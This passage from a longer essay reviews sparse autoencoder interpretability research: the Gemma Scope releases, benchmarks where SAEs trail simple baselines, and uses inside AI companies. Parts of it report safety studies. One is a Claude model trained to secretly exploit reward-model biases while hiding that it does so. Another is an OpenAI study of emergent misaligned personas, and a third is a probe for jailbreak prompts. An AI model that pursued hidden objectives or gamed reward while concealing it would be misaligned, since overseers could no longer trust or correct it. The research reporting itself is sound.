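Some of the 14 releases listed under people's names probably came from students or employees of larger institutions. Still, five are Chanin's alone, including SAEs for Gemma 4, Google's next generation of open models, and for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Bartosz Cywinski published an SAE for a 32-billion-parameter model. Bricken and colleagues expected SAE research to need a large company's engineering. They were right about covering every layer of a model, but by 2026 individuals could train a useful SAE for a single layer of a fairly large one.

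### Whether outsiders would have had such tools anyway

Llama Scope appeared in October 2024, within three months of Gemma Scope. Its team, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, used OpenAI's TopK rule to train 256 models on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the 32 layers, they trained SAEs at three sites and a transcoder, all at widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

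Gemma Scope gave outsiders SAEs for every layer of a capable open model about three months before Llama Scope did. As with the 16 days between Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers, the gap may differ from how long the wait would have been without the earlier release. The Llama Scope team cited Gemma Scope and compared their suite with it, so Google may have influenced what they built or how quickly they finished. Without Gemma Scope, the wait could have been longer than three months, but nothing published shows how much longer.

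Llama Scope could have replaced only part of Gemma Scope. It had no range of sparsity levels, and its two widths per layer are too few to study how latents split as the dictionary grows. A researcher who only wanted to steer a model or trace a circuit through its layers could have switched to Llama with little loss, but the width and sparsity experiments in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* would have required much more compute without Gemma Scope. Most of Gemma Scope's counterfactual value therefore probably lies in its many SAEs that differ only in width or sparsity.

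The published training methods also helped people who did not use Gemma Scope. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes how the company, which builds interpretability tools, trained its own SAEs for Llama 3. Goodfire took most of its settings from Anthropic's April 2024 notes. The team knew that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs did better on some measures, but worried that some of their latents were active very often, and wanted to finish quickly. Goodfire had money and a clear product, so the published methods were enough. Students and independent researchers gained more from trained weights because the cost of training was their main obstacle.

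Gemma Scope also seems to have steered research towards Gemma. Of the 40 language models on Neuronpedia in October 2026, 18 were versions of Gemma, 12 of Qwen and three of Llama. Google's second release accounts for part of Gemma's share, and researchers had other reasons to choose Gemma, including its range of sizes.

The availability of released SAEs probably influenced which layers researchers studied. Engels and his co-authors said that they picked their two layers because of the number of SAEs available. Two years later, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trained its own SAEs and could have used any layer of any open model, but it still used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the only layer of that model for which Gemma Scope has every width. The paper may have used this model because the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues does, but Gemma Scope had made it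 easier for them to choose that model.

Concentrating on one layer makes results comparable. But if a finding depends on some peculiarity of a small base model from 2024, everyone who works on that model will make the same mistake. The researchers who tested labels across languages guarded against this by repeating their work on Llama, which was possible only because a second open suite of autoencoders existed.

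### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, almost nine months after its interpretability team had said that it was giving SAE research lower priority. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the contents:

| Tool | Layers | Models | Widths |
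|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites per layer | Every layer | All five | 16,384 and 262,144 |
| SAEs in more widths and sparsity levels | Four layers | All five | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Transcoders | Every layer | All five | 16,384 and 262,144 |
| Crosscoders | Four layers together | All five | 65,536 to about 1 million |
| Cross-layer transcoders | All layers together | 270M and 1B only | 262,144 and 524,288 |

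Two of these tools address features that a model spreads over several layers, a problem that had worried Anthropic in 2024. A crosscoder is a single dictionary for several layers. Each latent reads from one layer and can help reconstruct that layer and later ones, so a feature that persists through the model doesn't need a separate latent at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to MLPs. Each latent reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones.

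McDougall and colleagues start the multi-layer tools from SAEs they have already trained, because training from random weights takes too much compute. Joining the single-layer dictionaries would produce many duplicates, since neighbouring layers often have latents for the same concept. The program therefore goes through the layers in order and, whenever it selects a latent, excludes the most similar latent in each later layer.

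The release also fixes some weaknesses of the first. It includes a version of each tool for the instruction-tuned models, which the first suite barely covered. The team took prompts from two public collections of user conversations, had the Gemma models answer them, and continued training the base-model SAEs on the resulting activations. The SAEs use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption. The main flaw of the 2024 JumpReLU SAEs was latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens, and an additional penalty on very active latents eliminated them.

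Like its predecessor, Gemma Scope 2 has a licence that allows reuse with attribution. Neuronpedia built a demonstration of it that focuses on safety-relevant latents in the 27B model. The 2024 release is still available for people who work with Gemma 2.

McDougall and colleagues also changed which problems they hoped outsiders would work on. They were less excited about new SAE designs and more interested in circuits and practical uses, such as debugging odd behaviour. They asked other researchers to find tasks where SAEs could be compared with simple baselines.

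### What remains out of reach

According to Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2 required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The first release used roughly a fifth as much storage. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 110 petabytes for one month would cost about $2.2 million, nearly nine times the annual budget Lin requested for Neuronpedia in 2024. Google may not have held all the data at once, and would pay less than a customer, but an academic group could not afford even a small fraction of this.

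Some tools were too expensive for Google to provide at every size. The size of a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers if each layer has a fixed number of latents, because each latent needs a separate direction for every layer it writes to. Suppose that one for Gemma 3 27B had 524,288 latents spread evenly over its 62 layers. An average latent would write to 31.5 layers, so the decoder would need

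$$524{,}288 \times 31.5 \times 5{,}376 \approx 89\ \text{billion weights},$$

more than three times as many as the language model has. Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. An outsider who wants to trace circuits in the 27B model can use the ordinary transcoders, which need more latents to account for the same share of an output, and so produce maps that are harder to read.

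The larger models are hard to run. The widest residual-stream SAE for Gemma 3 27B has about 11 billion weights, or 45 gigabytes, and the language model needs another 54 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight. Together they are too large for an ordinary workstation, though a university can rent the hardware by the hour. Hosting on Neuronpedia saves users that expense but limits them to the experiments the site supports.

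Outsiders still cannot run SAEs on Claude or on OpenAI's main GPT models because, whatever hardware they have, they cannot get a closed model's activations. The access table for 2024 would look much the same for those companies' later flagships. Both companies have contributed to open research on smaller models. Anthropic helps to fund Neuronpedia, which in 2026 added several of Anthropic's newer methods, including one that translates a model's activations into plain English. Neuronpedia's posts from April to August 2026 are mostly about such methods and less about new SAEs. All of them run on models with public weights, so outsiders can now copy a frontier laboratory's techniques much sooner than they can apply them to its models.

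## Later tests of whether sparse autoencoders are useful

Doubts about the usefulness of SAEs date back to the 2024 releases. When Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet came out, the essay *EIS XIII* (2024) scored it against predictions the essay's author had made beforehand. The paper gained $1-p$ points for each predicted result it contained and lost $p$ points for each it did not, where $p$ was the probability the author had given that result. A paper that did as well as expected would score about zero, and Anthropic's scored −0.74. The author objected that Anthropic had shown attractive, hand-picked examples but had not shown that SAEs could compete with other tools for finding and fixing faults in a model.

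In early 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and three colleagues, listed cases where SAEs had helped with a practical task, such as removing bias from a classifier or stopping a model from writing regular expressions. Each case came from a close study of one example, and the studies varied in how carefully they compared SAEs with other methods. Few researchers had published cases where SAEs had not helped.

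### Steering and detection against simpler methods

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several low-compute ways of finding a direction for a concept. They ran the released Gemma Scope SAEs on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, at two layers of each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the SAEs' latents. Methods that learn from examples received 144 per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

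In the detection test, each method scores passages for the presence of a concept. The researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the steering test, each method pushes the model towards the concept while the model answers ordinary instructions. Another language model then gives the answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0.

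| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the AxBench team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent picked using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
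| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Picking the latent with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAEs often had a latent that tracked the concept, but the published label pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels were partly responsible, because automatic labelling favours single words over abstract ideas. The detection test was also fairly easy, since counting words did almost as well as the latents picked with labelled examples.

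Faulty labels are a weaker explanation for the steering results, because the better-chosen latents did not improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept may do little to produce it in the model's output.

*AxBench* also reverses a result from the Sonnet paper, where latents steered better than differences between average activations computed from one or two examples. With 72 examples for each average, the differences scored 0.239 and the latents 0.165, although both scores are poor on a scale that goes up to 2.

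Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve SAE steering by replacing the latents' labels. They too used Gemma Scope, on two layers of the 9B model. They took the new labels from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, a program looked for a latent that was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They kept the best 50 matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

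This is a real improvement, but on an easier question. Wu and colleagues asked whether an SAE can supply a concept that somebody names, while Jørgensen and Hansen asked whether the best-matched latents do what their new labels predict. They also took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used other concepts, and their simpler labels also helped prompting. Their method needs labelled data, so it loses one of the main attractions of SAEs. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful for checking labels than in products.

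### Google DeepMind's test and its change of priority

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the team behind Gemma Scope, reported their own search for a task that SAEs did well. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already come close to the best existing method on some easier task.

They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreak prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses all 3,584 numbers in an activation and can fit incidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few latents should have to rely on the concept itself.

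The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. The results were the opposite of what they expected:

- The linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.
- No single latent could fit even the training prompts.
- Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.
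- Training the released SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it used only the SAE's reconstruction. Its score fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 after the extra training, so the SAEs discarded some of the information about harmful intent.

Because the linear probe was nearly perfect, an SAE could at best match it on this task. The SAEs also helped the linear probe by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the best latents responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed such differences before training any of the final probes, so the linear probe could not learn them. Anyone can download Gemma and the original SAEs, but one of the test datasets was internal to Google, so nobody outside can repeat the test exactly.

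Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test, also with Gemma Scope, on many classification tasks, including ones with few examples or wrong labels, where SAEs seemed most likely to help. SAEs won on some datasets, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that the team could not design a combination of methods including SAEs that consistently beat a combination without them. Two of the five researchers, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were on DeepMind's interpretability team, so the two negative results are not fully independent. It may matter more that both results came from people who had helped build the SAEs they were testing.

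Smith and colleagues announced that they were lowering the priority of basic SAE research. They wrote that their own result would not have been enough to change direction, but they were worried that anyone had found so few clear successes. They reasoned that if SAEs were a large advance in interpretability, it should be easy to find tasks where they outperform other methods. They speculated that the field had "over-invested" in SAEs. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and they thought future work should study why SAEs fail instead of trying to lower reconstruction error.

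### Whether SAEs find the model's own concepts

If SAE latents were the concepts a model really uses, a failure on one task would matter less, because practical uses would probably follow. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and six colleagues tested whether SAEs produce a complete list of basic units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, whose weights are public.

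"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether SAE latents are complete and basic. To test completeness, it moved latents from a wide SAE into a narrower one. Some of these latents improved the narrow SAE's reconstructions, so they carried information the narrow SAE had missed. To test whether latents are basic, it trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Many latents broke down into simpler ones, such as a latent for Einstein that split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These results suggest that neither a wide SAE nor a narrow one gives a complete list of basic features, and that the best width depends on the purpose.

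The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random values its training starts from. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only those values, and only about 30% of the latents matched. Smith and colleagues agreed that SAEs were far from capturing a true set of concepts and doubted that such a set exists.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual quality measures would show that an SAE had learned very little. They first used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, every SAE design explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the directions,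 while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The team then trained their own SAEs on the open language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, first normally and then with parts of the SAE held at random values. The scores below are for Gemma 2 2B, and each cell compares a partly random SAE with a fully trained one of the same design and sparsity.

| What the team held fixed | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one latent | Editing one fact without changing others |
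|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder directions, kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | not given here | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder directions, completely random | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder directions, completely random | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The SAE with nearly fixed directions also came close on interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for the trained one. But it is a less random baseline than it sounds, because it had plenty of room to learn. The team let each direction drift until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction that drifts this far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

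The completely random versions are the fairer test. They did clearly worse at reconstruction and at editing facts, which suggests that training does find something. But a random decoder did as well as a trained one at finding concepts with a single latent, probably because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found a similar weakness. In many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights got interpretability scores close to those from trained models.

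### Successes inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI reported using SAEs on their own models. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise in which they gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases while hiding that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three found it, using SAEs along with searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The team that failed could only talk to the model, as a customer would.

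Later work at Anthropic makes it less clear how much the SAEs contributed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a follow-up in which AI agents did the investigating. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with an SAE trained without those documents. The successful SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents an SAE trained on general text, it did not reliably raise their success rate. That SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

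Anthropic's circuit tracing, also from March 2025, uses cross-layer transcoders to produce maps called attribution graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated latents for Texas before it produced "Austin". The graphs also suggested that the model picks a rhyme such as "rabbit" before it writes the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same in Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method, which is some reassurance that the graphs were not misleading. Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

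OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from June 2025, uses an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes becomes malicious on unrelated topics too. OpenAI's team ran the SAE on GPT-4o's activations before and after such fine-tuning and found that several of the latents that changed represented misaligned personas. One of them, for a toxic persona, controlled the behaviour most strongly, and the team could use it to predict which models would misbehave.

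The negative tests all used models with public weights, and most used Gemma Scope. These three successes came from private models, so outsiders cannot check whether a simpler method would have found the same thing.

### Finding concepts nobody named in advance

The persona result fits an argument that defenders of SAEs make. *Position* (2025), which supports using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, argues that their failures concern tasks where the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or steer towards it. Labelled examples for these tasks exist or are easy to produce, so a supervised method should do better. SAEs are better suited to finding concepts the researcher doesn't already know, such as what biases a model or which features of medical data predict an illness. *AxBench* and the harmful-intent test provide little evidence about such tasks.

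DeepMind's question-mark latent supports this view, because the team was not looking for it and doubted that linear probes alone would have revealed the problem. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the passages that most strongly activate a linear probe. Anthropic's agents are a more serious problem for the argument, because they were looking for something unknown and the SAE had no latent for it. An SAE can reveal a concept its user did not expect, but only if the concept was common enough in the SAE's training data to get a latent. An SAE is less likely to have a latent for a rare or deliberately hidden objective.

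Defenders can also argue that better SAEs might succeed where current ones failed. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version of SAEs, as long as nobody mistakes this for evidence that current SAEs work well.

### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Anthropic still uses SAEs and attribution graphs, but its newest method for reading activations is the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA reconstructs an activation from a readable representation, in this case a paragraph of text. One copy of the language model describes the activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

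Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the reply. In the hidden-objective test, agents with an NLA could find the root cause without seeing any training data.

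NLA descriptions often include false details about the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check them by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum although a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's description suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph confirmed this by showing that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool. SAE-type methods, once Anthropic's main hope for reading a model, have thus become one of several checks on a more convenient tool. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says SAEs and attribution graphs have taught the company a great deal, but calls their outputs complex.

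Google DeepMind has not made SAEs its main project again. By the time it released Gemma Scope 2, the team had described a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to using whatever methods solve a practical problem.

OpenAI's position is harder to establish because it has to be pieced together from papers. In November 2025 Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, and colleagues published a different approach that trains small language models with most weights set to zero, so that their circuits are simple from the start. By May 2026 Dan Mossing, who co-wrote the persona paper, and Kantamneni, who led the critical study of probing, had both moved to Anthropic's NLA team.

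### How the method's worth changes the value of the releases

If SAEs are worth half as much as people thought in 2024, the benefit of each release roughly halves while its cost stays the same. This weakens the case for additional programmes more than the case for the first. Suppose that one programme alone would have brought useful SAEs forward by 12 months, that two more would together have added another 3 months, and that each programme costs 4 units. The table uses these invented figures to show the net value for different values of a month's progress.

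| Value of one month's progress | First programme | Two further programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | −5 |
| 0.25 | −1 | −7.25 |

The first programme pays for itself if a month is worth more than a third of a unit. The threshold for the other two is eight times higher. Someone who takes the negative tests at face value could therefore think that one SAE programme was a good investment and three were too many.

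The conclusion changes if the successes inside the companies are the better evidence. If SAEs do help companies audit their own models, each company needs its own expertise, since OpenAI could not have studied GPT-4o with Anthropic's SAE. The second and third programmes would then duplicate the first much less than assumed in the table.

Gemma Scope was also useful because researchers used it to show where SAEs do badly. The worse SAEs are, the more the field gains from learning this early. If half of the field's roughly 50 people in 2024 worked on SAEs, and tests on Gemma Scope led a fifth of those to move to something better six months sooner, the field would have saved 30 person-months of work. The shares are guesses, but there could have been no such saving if outsiders had been unable to run the SAEs.

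The three releases may also have contributed to the over-investment that DeepMind's team described. Three leading companies publishing similar results so close together probably made SAEs look like a safer choice for students and funders than one company would have. Nobody has measured this effect. If it was large, some of the over-investment in SAEs after 2024 would not have happened with a single release.
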